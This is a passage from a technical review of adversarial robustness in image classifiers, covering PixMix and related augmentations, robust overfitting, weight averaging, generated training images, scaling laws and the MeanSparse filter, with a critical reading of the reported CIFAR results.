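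According to the slides, the general claim is unproven: "We cannot prove it (yet)." The phishing sample consists of pages that left the detector uncertain, so it could miss successful gradient attacks, which can make the detector confident that a phishing page is harmless. Attackers also need less expertise than they once did, because AI agents can write gradient attacks against some published defences, as Carlini and colleagues showed in 2025. Researchers still make the objection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detectors, where outsiders cannot see the gradients and are not meant to query the detector.

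Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned the objection into a cost calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs no more often on attacked inputs than on others. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

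(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z, which simplifies to z = pA

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points, so it needs at least 94.05% accuracy. This calculation leaves out the extra cost of training the robust model.

The second assumption favours robust models. Suppose that one CIFAR-10 network has 95.6% clean accuracy and fails under every attack, while another has the 87.1% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public model. The robust network makes fewer errors overall only if attacks exceed about 16% of inputs. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 2%. By this calculation, robust models do better where attacks are common or especially harmful, as in fraud detection. This gives little reason to avoid data augmentation, which usually leaves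 clean accuracy unchanged or improves it.

The usual reply to the objection is that adversarial error measures how close a classifier is to failure, whether or not anyone is looking for it. A change too small to alter what a picture shows should not alter its label. Each labelled test image therefore gives the correct label for all the images very close to it, and the attack searches for the one the classifier handles worst. Gilmer and colleagues accept this as a reason to study small changes, provided that researchers present the work as machine learning and not as security. Raff and colleagues also find laboratory attacks useful for understanding what a model can and cannot do.

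Gilmer and the other co-authors argued that a classifier with more errors overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author and the lead author of the FGSM paper, disagreed in a separate passage, arguing that attackers care more about whether they can find an error easily and repeat it. FGSM reaches only a tiny share of all possible images, but on an undefended model it finds an error there nearly every time.

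The reply justifies adversarial error as a diagnostic measure but not as a predictor of security. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended small-norm attacks as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that the best solutions as of 2018 did not seem to carry over. More recent results from Scionis and colleagues under several norms suggest the same.

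### How PixMix alters the training images

PixMix is the main example of an augmentation whose designers judged it by a scorecard. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to add structure to the training images. Fractals have structure because they repeat shapes at many scales, whereas random noise makes an image harder to describe exactly but contains no organised patterns. They downloaded 14,230 fractals from collections on DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, and added 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images that strongly activate a chosen neuron in a trained network. The visualisations came from the early layers of several networks and look like dense, repeating textures.

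PixMix processes each training image in four steps:

1. With a probability of one half, apply a random standard operation, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colour levels.
2. Choose a number of mixing rounds at random, from zero to four.
3. In each round, choose at random between a freshly altered copy of the original image and a picture from the collection.
4. Combine the chosen picture with the current image, either by addition or by multiplication, again at random.

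If x is a pixel value in the current image and m is the matching value in the other picture, the results are

addition: a·x + b·m; multiplication: xᵃ · mᵇ

The numbers a and b come independently from a Beta distribution, so they need not sum to 1. For x = 0.5, m = 0.8, a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, addition gives 0.64 and multiplication gives about 0.54. The image keeps its original label because a fractal belongs to none of the classes.

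Under these rules, one image in ten gets only the usual crop and flip, and about 61% have at least one fractal or feature visualisation mixed in. PixMix averages two rounds per image, so it takes less processing than AugMix, which can need up to nine operations.

### Results for eight training methods

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common mid-sized design, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with each of the eight methods. They measured adversarial error using PGD with 20 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR budget. One of the methods, Outlier Exposure, is designed for anomaly detection and trains a network to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated images. They ran AugMix without its consistency loss to save memory, so its results may understate how well the full method performs.

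The anomaly column gives AUROC, where higher is better. For the other columns, lower is better. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

| Training | Clean error | Corruptions | Consistency | Adversarial | Calibration | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 4.4 | 26.4 | 3.4 | 91.3 | 22.7 | 91.9 |
| Cutout | 3.6 | 25.9 | 3.7 | 96.0 | 17.8 | 91.4 |
| Mixup | 4.2 | 21.0 | 2.9 | 93.3 | 12.1 | 88.2 |
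| CutMix | 4.0 | 26.5 | 3.5 | 92.1 | 18.6 | 92.0 |
| AutoAugment | 3.9 | 22.2 | 3.6 | 95.1 | 14.8 | 93.2 |
| AugMix | 4.3 | 12.4 | 1.7 | 86.8 | 9.4 | 89.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | 4.6 | 25.1 | 3.4 | 92.9 | 13.0 | 98.4 |
| PixMix | 4.2 | 9.5 | 1.7 | 82.1 | 3.7 | 97.0 |

And these are the results for CIFAR-100:

| Training | Clean error | Corruptions | Consistency | Adversarial | Calibration | Anomaly |
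|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 21.3 | 50.0 | 10.7 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Cutout | 19.9 | 51.5 | 11.9 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 74.3 |
| Mixup | 21.1 | 48.0 | 9.5 | 97.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| CutMix | 20.3 | 51.5 | 12.0 | 97.0 | 29.3 | 74.4 |
| AutoAugment | 19.6 | 47.0 | 11.2 | 98.1 | 24.9 | 80.4 |
| AugMix | 20.6 | 35.4 | 6.5 | 95.6 | 18.8 | 84.9 |
| Outlier Exposure | 21.9 | 51.5 | 11.3 | 97.2 | 15.2 | 90.3 |
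| PixMix | 20.3 | 30.5 | 5.7 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

PixMix reduced adversarial error from 91.3% to 82.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.8% to 92.9% on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy therefore roughly doubled on both datasets, from 8.7% to 17.9% and from 3.2% to 7.1%, but remained very low for such a small perturbation budget. AutoAttack might lower it further. Hendrycks and colleagues have released the trained weights, so anyone can check.

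Cutout, mixup, CutMix and AutoAugment all raised adversarial error on both datasets, though CutMix's 0.2-point increase on CIFAR-100 could be chance. Of these four, Cutout and AutoAugment had the lowest clean error, but they had the two highest adversarial errors of all eight methods on both datasets. Measuring corruption error would not have revealed the problem either, because AutoAugment and mixup lowered it on both datasets while raising adversarial error. Eight networks are too few to establish how these measures relate in general, but the results show why a scorecard needs to include adversarial error.

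The tables do not fully support the paper's claim to be first. Hendrycks and colleagues write that every other method makes at least one measure worse than the baseline of crops and flips. AugMix beats that baseline on all five CIFAR-100 measures and on clean error, though its adversarial gain is only 1.2 points. On CIFAR-10 its anomaly score is worse than the baseline's, so PixMix is still the only method that improves all five measures on both datasets.

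The same claim fails more clearly on ImageNet. The paper's ImageNet table has twelve columns, covering clean error, three kinds of altered image, consistency, calibration and anomaly detection. AutoAugment and AugMix both beat the baseline in all twelve, so PixMix was not the first to do so. PixMix does beat both methods in most columns, often by a wide margin.

Hendrycks and colleagues left adversarial error out of that table because, they explain, accuracy fell to zero at 2/255 for all the methods they tested. Reporting the 100% error rates would have shown readers that PixMix gives no measurable protection against this attack on full-sized photographs, though it would not have helped to rank the methods. An appendix table also omits adversarial error, even though it adds two adversarially trained ImageNet networks that might well have kept some accuracy.

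The corruption and calibration columns also overlap. The calibration figures in the two CIFAR tables come from corrupted images, so a method that handles corruption well has an advantage in both. The choice of images can reverse a result. On CIFAR-10, mixup reduced calibration error from 22.7% to 12.1% on corrupted images but raised it from 6.4% to 12.5% on clean ones.

### Fractals, feature visualisations and the adversarial column

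Hendrycks and colleagues trained further CIFAR-100 networks with parts of PixMix removed or replaced. These experiments, called ablations, make it possible to separate the effect of the mixing procedure from the effect of the pictures:

| Mixed into the training images | Clean error | Corruptions | Adversarial | Anomaly (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.3 | 50.0 | 96.8 | 77.7 |
| Altered copies of the image only | 19.9 | 34.1 | 96.7 | 86.5 |
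| Black-and-white fractals from FractalDB | 20.3 | 33.9 | 98.2 | 82.5 |
| Images from the generator StyleGAN | 20.4 | 37.3 | 97.0 | 83.7 |
| Photographs from the internet | 19.6 | 34.5 | 94.7 | 86.2 |
| Generated pictures of overlapping squares | 21.3 | 36.2 | 94.1 | 81.8 |
| Colour fractals | 20.3 | 32.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 |
| Feature visualisations | 21.5 | 30.3 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| Colour fractals and feature visualisations (standard PixMix) | 20.3 | 30.5 | 92.9 | 89.3 |

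Most of PixMix's gain on corrupted images does not depend on the fractals and feature visualisations it mixes in. Mixing each image only with altered copies of itself reduced corruption error by 15.9 points, compared with 19.5 for full PixMix, but it reduced adversarial error by only 0.1 points, compared with 3.9. Almost all of the adversarial gain therefore depends on the added pictures, mainly the feature visualisations. Used alone, these reduced adversarial error by 5.3 points, compared with 1.3 for colour fractals.

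The idea that structural complexity explains the results fits the corruption scores fairly well, since both sets of fractals beat the photographs and the simpler generated pictures. The adversarial scores are harder to reconcile with it. Under attack, the colour fractals did worse than photographs and overlapping squares, and the FractalDB pictures did worse than no mixing.

Feature visualisations may help because they are made in much the same way as adversarial images. A program adjusts an image to increase a neuron's response, usually by following the network's gradients with respect to the pixels, while an attack does much the same to increase the loss. A network that keeps its answer when such patterns cover the image may rely on them less, which would leave an attacker less to exploit. In another ablation, which fits this explanation, Hendrycks and colleagues generated the visualisations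 from the network they were training and updated them as it changed. This version of PixMix is closer to adversarial training, which also builds its images from the current network. Adversarial error fell to 90.6%, but this version was much slower, and calibration error rose from 8.1% to 12.7%.

No experiment tested this explanation directly, and none of the figures comes with a measure of variation between training runs. The standard mixture also trades some adversarial robustness for clean accuracy, since leaving out the fractals would have lowered adversarial error by 1.4 points but raised clean error by 1.2.

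### IPMix and later users of the protocol

*IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) built on PixMix and repeated its CIFAR-100 attack test. IPMix sends copies of the training image through several chains of random operations and averages the results, as AugMix does. Some operations alter the whole image. Others mix in a fractal, either across the whole image or inside a patch, which can be a square or a long, thin strip. Some of the mixing operations take each pixel's value from either the image or the fractal, according to a random mask. IPMix leaves the image's label unchanged.

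| Training | Adversarial error, PixMix paper | Adversarial error, IPMix paper |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Cutout | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Mixup | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| CutMix | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| AugMix | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| PixMix | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| IPMix | not tested | 89.4% |

The order is nearly the same in both papers, which mildly supports it. The first two rows agree exactly, so Huang and colleagues may have copied those figures instead of measuring them again. PixMix's error differs by 1.6 points between the papers, almost as much as the 1.9 points by which IPMix beats it. In a separate comparison on a larger network, Huang and colleagues report a spread of about 0.2 points for adversarial error, so the 1.6-point difference is more likely to come from small changes in the training settings than from chance.

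That comparison also contains an apparent misprint. For TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each image, it lists 96.3% error on corrupted images and 35.4% under attack. The other methods in the table have corruption errors between 27% and 51% and adversarial errors above 91%, so the two numbers were almost certainly swapped. A robust accuracy of 64.6% from such a simple method would also have been the most important result in the paper, and Huang and colleagues do not mention it.

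The protocol changed as others adopted it. In *IPMix*, Huang and colleagues give a calibration error of 14.6% for the network without special augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues report that figure for clean images, but their scorecard uses the 31.2% for corrupted images, so the two papers' calibration columns measure different things. The ImageNet table in *IPMix* also replaces the anomaly sources with two collections of difficult photographs, and it again has no adversarial column.

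Papers on later augmentations still use PixMix as the baseline. *DiffuseMix* (2024), which combines fractals with pictures from an image generator, reports better results than PixMix on four of the five CIFAR-100 measures and comparable results on anomaly detection. Under attack, *S²-FracMix* leads PixMix by 3.7 points if PixMix's error is taken from Hendrycks and colleagues, but the lead would be 2.1 points with the 91.3% error given for PixMix in the *IPMix* paper. Five years after the first scorecard of this kind, all these methods still misclassify about nine in ten CIFAR-100 images under attack at 2/255.

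### What a normalised chart hides

The PixMix paper opens with a chart of each method's normalised performance on the five measures. Normalising puts the measures on one scale, which makes it easy to see that PixMix leads on most of them, but the chart doesn't show how well the leading method performs in absolute terms.

One common way to normalise results gives the best method on each measure a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. On CIFAR-100, PixMix gets an adversarial score of 1 for classifying 7.1% of attacked images correctly, and Cutout gets 0 for 1.5%. PixMix also scores 1 on corrupted images, where it classifies 69.5% correctly, so its bars for the two measures would be equally long on a chart.

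The scores also depend on which methods are compared. Adding a network with 50% adversarial error, for example, would lower PixMix's adversarial score from 1 to about 0.12. A scorecard limited to ordinary training methods can therefore make a small improvement look like a solution.

Tables of relative change have a similar weakness because they don't show the error rates themselves. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) gives results for CIFAR-100 as percentage changes from standard training, averaged over several networks. At a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, mixup lowered adversarial error by 5.7% and AugMix by 0.3%, while AutoAugment raised it by 2.5%. A fall of 5.7% could mean that error fell from 98% to 92%, leaving a network nearly defenceless, or from 60% to 57%.

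A more informative comparison starts from clean error, since no attack or corruption test can be expected to bring a network's error below it. The gap between clean error and error on altered images is the damage that the alteration does:

| Test | Added error, crops and flips only | Added error, PixMix | Share of the damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 22.0 points | 5.3 points | 76% |
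| CIFAR-10, attack | 86.9 points | 77.9 points | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 28.7 points | 10.2 points | 64% |
| CIFAR-100, attack | 75.5 points | 72.6 points | 4% |

PixMix removes most of the damage from common corruptions and very little of the damage from a weak attack.

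## Augmentation and generated images within adversarial training

Under ordinary training, even PixMix left a CIFAR-10 network with 17.9% robust accuracy at 2/255. Adversarial training reaches about 50% at 8/255, a perturbation budget four times as large. Researchers tried adding augmentation to adversarial training, but for several years they found that it made almost no difference.

### Robust overfitting

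Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks lose robust accuracy on test images if they train for too long, whereas ordinary networks can usually train for a very long time without losing test accuracy. They repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues at 8/255 and attacked the network with ten-step PGD as training went on. At epoch 100, the schedule cut the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% soon afterwards, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept dropping.

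This fall in robust test accuracy is called robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found it on every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4%. When they continued training a public ImageNet model, its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves, but robust accuracy still fell, and from a lower peak. Larger networks reached higher peaks and then lost accuracy in the same way.

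The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training. To find that point without looking at the test set, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and attacked those. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% at the best point on the test set.

With early stopping, plain adversarial training also slightly outperformed the published result for TRADES, an earlier method that penalizes differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with 56.6% for TRADES, on the same network design and under the same 20-step attack. The published TRADES result had also relied on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy was 49.4%.

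They then tested whether augmentation could do the same job. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with each method at its best setting:

| Added to adversarial training | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-back images | 53.3% | 53.1% (at the chosen point) |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra photographs | 59.8% | 52.9% |

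Cutout and mixup made the decline in robust accuracy less severe but barely raised its peak. Weak settings did not prevent overfitting, and strong ones kept the network from fitting the training images well enough. Only the extra photographs, which an ordinary classifier had labelled, clearly raised the peak. With them, robust accuracy varied by several points from epoch to epoch late in training, so early stopping still mattered.

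*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for a small ResNet-20. Without extra augmentation, the network had 42.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Mixup and CutMix lowered this to between 39.9% and 40.9%, depending on whether the mixing came before or after the attack, and Cutout lowered it to 36.5% or less. Mixing before the attack raised accuracy under a second attack, CW, from 40.6% to 48.4% for CutMix. But CutMix barely changed the lower of the two accuracies, which was 40.6% without extra augmentation and 40.7% with CutMix.

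### Averaging the weights

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, made augmentation work by combining it with weight averaging. As training proceeds, the program keeps a second set of weights, θ′, and updates it after every step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Here θ is the current set of weights and τ is a number just below 1. Training continues from θ as usual, but the finished classifier uses θ′. With their τ of 0.999, the influence of any past step halves about every 693 steps, or about seven passes through CIFAR-10 at their batch size of 512 images.

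Averaging weights resembles a vote among versions of the network from different points in training. Suppose three versions each misclassify a different one of three images. Each is right on two of the three images, but a majority vote is right on all three. Averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the outputs if the outputs change almost linearly between one set of weights and another. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that this is roughly true of adversarially trained networks.

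For the vote to help, the networks must be about equally good and must make different mistakes. Networks trained with CutMix met both conditions. Without averaging, their robust accuracy stayed flat after the cut in learning rate, so later snapshots were as good as earlier ones. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three such snapshots on the 10,000 test images, and each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made.

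Cutout did not stop robust overfitting, so an average over its snapshots included some that had already got worse. It gained less from averaging than CutMix did, but still scored well above the baseline of random crops. Random crops alone also led to robust overfitting. Their best result came at τ = 0.9925, which halves a step's influence after about one pass through the data. Longer averages lowered robust accuracy with crops alone but kept helping with CutMix over the range tested.

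These are the robust accuracies for a Wide ResNet with 36 million weights, under AutoAttack and one further attack at 8/255:

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Random crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

The 52.5% follows from another experiment in the paper, in which combining two CutMix networks gave 56.35%, 3.82 points more than one alone. CutMix therefore seems to have been slightly worse than cropping until averaging was added. This explains why earlier researchers, who tested augmentations without long averages, saw no benefit.

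The first row fits this explanation less well. A network trained without augmentation should overfit badly and gain little from averaging, but it gained 7.5 points, more than with CutMix. Averaging may therefore also help in a way that does not depend on robust accuracy staying steady.

On a larger network with 267 million weights, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07% and clean accuracy from 85.3% to 87.3%. The improvement from CutMix is much larger than the variation between training runs. Ten of the smaller networks trained with crops averaged 54.44% robust accuracy, with a spread of 0.39 points, and ten trained with CutMix averaged 57.50%, with a spread of 0.24 points.

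The gain varied with the network and the data. A ResNet-18 gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy but lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, which suggests that small networks have trouble fitting images that are both mixed and attacked. This may also partly explain the poor results on the even smaller ResNet-20. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the gain was only half a point. Its pictures often contain several digits, and pasting part of another picture can make it unclear which digit the label refers to.

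### Hard and varied augmentations

An augmentation is hard if it changes images a great deal, and diverse if it produces many different images. Hardness alone does not predict how well an augmentation works in adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues got their best Cutout and CutMix results with patches 20 pixels wide, which cover 39% of a CIFAR image. Mixup worked best at α = 0.2, which leaves most images close to the originals, and even then it improved on the baseline by only 0.9 points.

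They suggest that augmentations should preserve fine detail. CutMix leaves the pixels on each side of the patch's edge unchanged, while mixup lays one image over another and blurs the detail of both. Reducing the number of colour levels and inverting the colours, which alter detail or colour across the whole image, also lowered robust accuracy. The suggestion is still a hypothesis because no experiment varied only the loss of detail.

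An earlier preprint of the same work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), also tested AutoAugment and its simpler successor, RandAugment. Both raised clean accuracy, which their designers had tuned them for, but lowered robust accuracy. AutoAugment had the same weakness under ordinary training in the PixMix scorecard.

To measure diversity, Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images from each source and looked for each one's nearest neighbour, using a measure of similarity based on a network's internal features. The neighbour could be a CIFAR-10 training image, a test image, or another image from the same source. Useful new images should be about as close to the test set as to the training set:

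| Source | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 95.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Cutout | 94.2% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| CutMix | 84.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| VDVAE (generator) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 87.5% |
| BigGAN (generator) | 11.5% | 10.5% | 78.0% |
| DDPM (generator) | 21.8% | 20.2% | 58.1% |
| Other real photographs | 30.1% | 29.2% | 40.7% |

CutMix was the most diverse of the three augmentations and gave the highest robust accuracy. But diversity does not fully explain the results. Cutout scored about the same as mixup on diversity but worked clearly better, and CutMix improved robust accuracy more than VDVAE or BigGAN did.

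### A million generated images

The last rows of the table suggested a different kind of augmentation, which is to add generated images. An image generator trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can still produce as many new images as a researcher wants. Rebuffi and colleagues drew 100,000 images per class from each of three generators and mixed them with the originals during adversarial training.

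Images from DDPM, a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing random noise step by step, helped most. On the Wide ResNet with 36 million weights, a million DDPM images raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 60.7%. The gain was 1.6 points with BigGAN and 1.1 with VDVAE, whose images were mostly close to one another. Training on the DDPM images alone gave better results than training on the real images alone.

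CutMix added nothing to this on the smaller network, whose robust accuracy stayed at 60.7%, but it raised the larger network's from 63.6% to 64.2%. Similarly, with half a million real photographs from outside CIFAR-10, CutMix lowered the small network's robust accuracy by one point and raised the large one's by 0.7 points. Once a network is trained on enough varied images, mixing them further seems to help only if the network is large enough.

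The preprint later became two conference papers, one on augmentation and one, led by Gowal, on generated images. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues used a better diffusion model and up to 50 million images, and their network of 267 million weights reached 70.69%. Peng and colleagues redesigned the network the same year, which added only 0.4 points.

A later experiment shows how much of such a score can depend on the images. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper, trained one network design for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images, taken from Zekai Wang's collection:

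| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Only the generated images differed between the rows, so they account for the whole 17-point gain. The networks were vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another and tend to overfit small datasets, so other designs might gain less. The generated images also raised clean accuracy by 17 points, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. Wu and colleagues did not need early stopping and used the final weights of every run, including one that lasted 10,000 epochs.

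### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how much larger networks and more images could improve this approach. They trained eight sizes of Wide ResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. An FID of 0 means the statistics match.

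They then fitted a formula for the test loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images of that quality. B′ and E′ both depend on the images' FID:

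B′ = B · (1 + FID)^q and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^p

The researchers fitted A, B, E and the exponents to their results. The formula also predicted the loss well for two sets of generated images left out of the fitting, which is good evidence that it holds within the range they tested.

It also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of images. Training took about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, partly because each image needed ten attack steps. For good images, the best network size grew roughly as the 0.48th power of the computation, and the best number of images as the 0.52th power. With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about three times as large and trained on a little over three times as many images.

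By this rule, the network of Zekai Wang and colleagues was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on correspondingly more images. It reached 71.59%, 0.9 points more than the larger network, with less than a third of the weights. A smaller network also takes less computation to run after training.

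For their best result, they trained a larger network on 500 million samples, with one CIFAR-10 training image for every seven drawn from a pool of 300 million generated images. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. Training took more than 10²¹ operations. The rule of 7,822 × N × D gives about 2 × 10²⁰ for the network of Zekai Wang and colleagues. The new network was larger and trained on about five times as many samples, so the extra three points of robust accuracy took roughly seven times the computation.

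The formula predicts that, even with perfect images, robust accuracy will level off at about 90% as training is scaled up, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do this. These computing estimates are very uncertain because they extend the fitted curve to a billion times the computation of the team's largest run. They also assume Wide ResNets and the same training method, so a better network or method could change them.

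### Attacked images that people also mislabel

The 90% ceiling could reflect a flaw in the formula or a limit of the test itself. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals.

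On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4. If the people were also right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's ceiling.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had apparently changed the picture into one of a different class. In one example, an attacked picture of a horse no longer looks like a horse to people.

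These results challenge the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. Fort had made the same point when discussing "Ensemble everything everywhere", using two images and a lecture audience, and this study supports it with thousands. The results also mean that a perfect score on the standard CIFAR-10 test may be the wrong target, since a network could reach it only by giving some images labels that people would reject.

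The exact ceiling is much less certain, because the estimate relies on three people, all from the research team, and assumes they would have made no mistakes on the 7,371 images they did not see. The attack also explains only part of the 9.5-point shortfall. People's accuracy was about a quarter lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they mislabelled roughly 11% to 15% of the originals. Those errors account for three or four points of the shortfall on the full test set. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack.

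Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This revised score is too high, because the researchers checked only the images that the network got wrong. Some of the attacked images that it classified "correctly" may also have lost their original content, and those stayed in the test. The attack builds its images for one network, so the images it builds for another network would need to be checked separately.

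### Scores above 74%

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) raised the score of Bartoldson's network without further training. Their method adds a filter before each activation function. The filter works separately on each channel, the grid of values that one learned pattern detector produces. A single pass through the training images gives the channel's mean and standard deviation. The filter then replaces any value within a chosen fraction of a standard deviation of the mean with the mean itself, and leaves other values unchanged.

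If a channel has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.40, and the fraction is a quarter, values between 0.10 and 0.30 all become 0.20, while 0.35 stays as it is. Amini and colleagues reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but that an attacker can exploit them. A filter that is too wide also removes useful information. On one CIFAR-10 network, a fraction of a quarter raised accuracy under Auto-PGD from 73.9% to 74.7%, while a half lowered it to 72.4% and reduced clean accuracy by almost a percentage point.

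On Bartoldson's network, the filter raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.68% to 93.63%. It also raised the best scores at the time on CIFAR-100, from 42.67% to 44.78%, and on ImageNet, from 59.56% to 62.12%.

The filter creates flat steps, much like the rounding in the cat-and-dog classifier, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. They report that it also helps against black-box attacks, and that an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the filters removes only a small part of the gain. Those tests make a complete failure unlikely, and the underlying network is still adversarially trained. But the gain is only 1.6 points, so a moderately better attack could remove much of it. The filter did not make ordinarily trained networks robust.

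Wu and colleagues trained transformers that came within 0.3 points of this score without such a filter. Their largest network reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was 95.76%, two points higher than Bartoldson's. It trained for 10,000 epochs. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as is usual in this work, that is 500 million samples, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues used. But Wu and colleagues drew them from only 50 million different generated images, so repeating images apparently did little harm.

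Two claims from 2026 are higher than 75.28%, but neither is directly comparable. Habibi and colleagues report 76.6% for their oscillator network, which has not been tested with an attack tailored to the oscillators. The other claim comes from Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which replaces the last layer of Bartoldson's network. The usual last layer computes a weighted sum for each class. Wang's version measures the distance between an image's internal features and a typical example of each class, which it calculates partly from the other images in the same batch.

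Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang recognised that the new layer masks gradients, so he made adversarial examples on two smoother stand-ins for the network, tried them on the real one, and added Square Attack. This is more careful than running AutoAttack alone. But the original network, which has no masking, scored 74.1% on this test and 73.71% under AutoAttack, so the test is slightly weaker on such a network. The 76.4% also needs an independent re-test, because Wang designed both the defence and the attack.

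### Gains from data, model and method

The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 form a chain from 53.7% to 75.3%, and most links differ from the one before in only one or two respects:

| Change | Robust accuracy | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average the weights, with crops only | 53.7% → 54.4% | Method |
| Add a million DDPM images | 54.4% → 60.7% | Data |
| Use a larger network | 60.7% → 63.6% | Model |
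| Use a better generator, up to 50 million images and longer training | 63.6% → 70.7% | Mostly data |
| Use a smaller network and more images for the same computation | 70.7% → 71.6% | Balance of model and data |
| Use a larger network and more computation | 71.6% → 73.7% | Model and data |
| Add the MeanSparse filter | 73.7% → 75.3% | Method |

Generated images account for up to 13 of the 22 points. Their exact contribution is unknown because the fourth row combines several changes, but Wu and colleagues tested different shares of generated images, and their results make it likely that the images mattered most. None of the seven steps added a new photograph. All the generators learned from the 50,000 original training images, and the gain came from turning those into a much larger and more varied collection. Mathematical work on how many examples robust learning needs gives one reason to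 expect this gain.

The chain omits CutMix because its 3.1 points do not add to the gain from generated images. CutMix is most useful to someone with a small dataset and no good image generator for it. Changes to the network's design have contributed less than the images, though results from transformers suggest that design could contribute more. With about as many samples as Bartoldson's network, the best transformer was 1.3 points more robust, but part of that may come from its different optimiser and training settings.

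### Augmentation as a cheaper substitute

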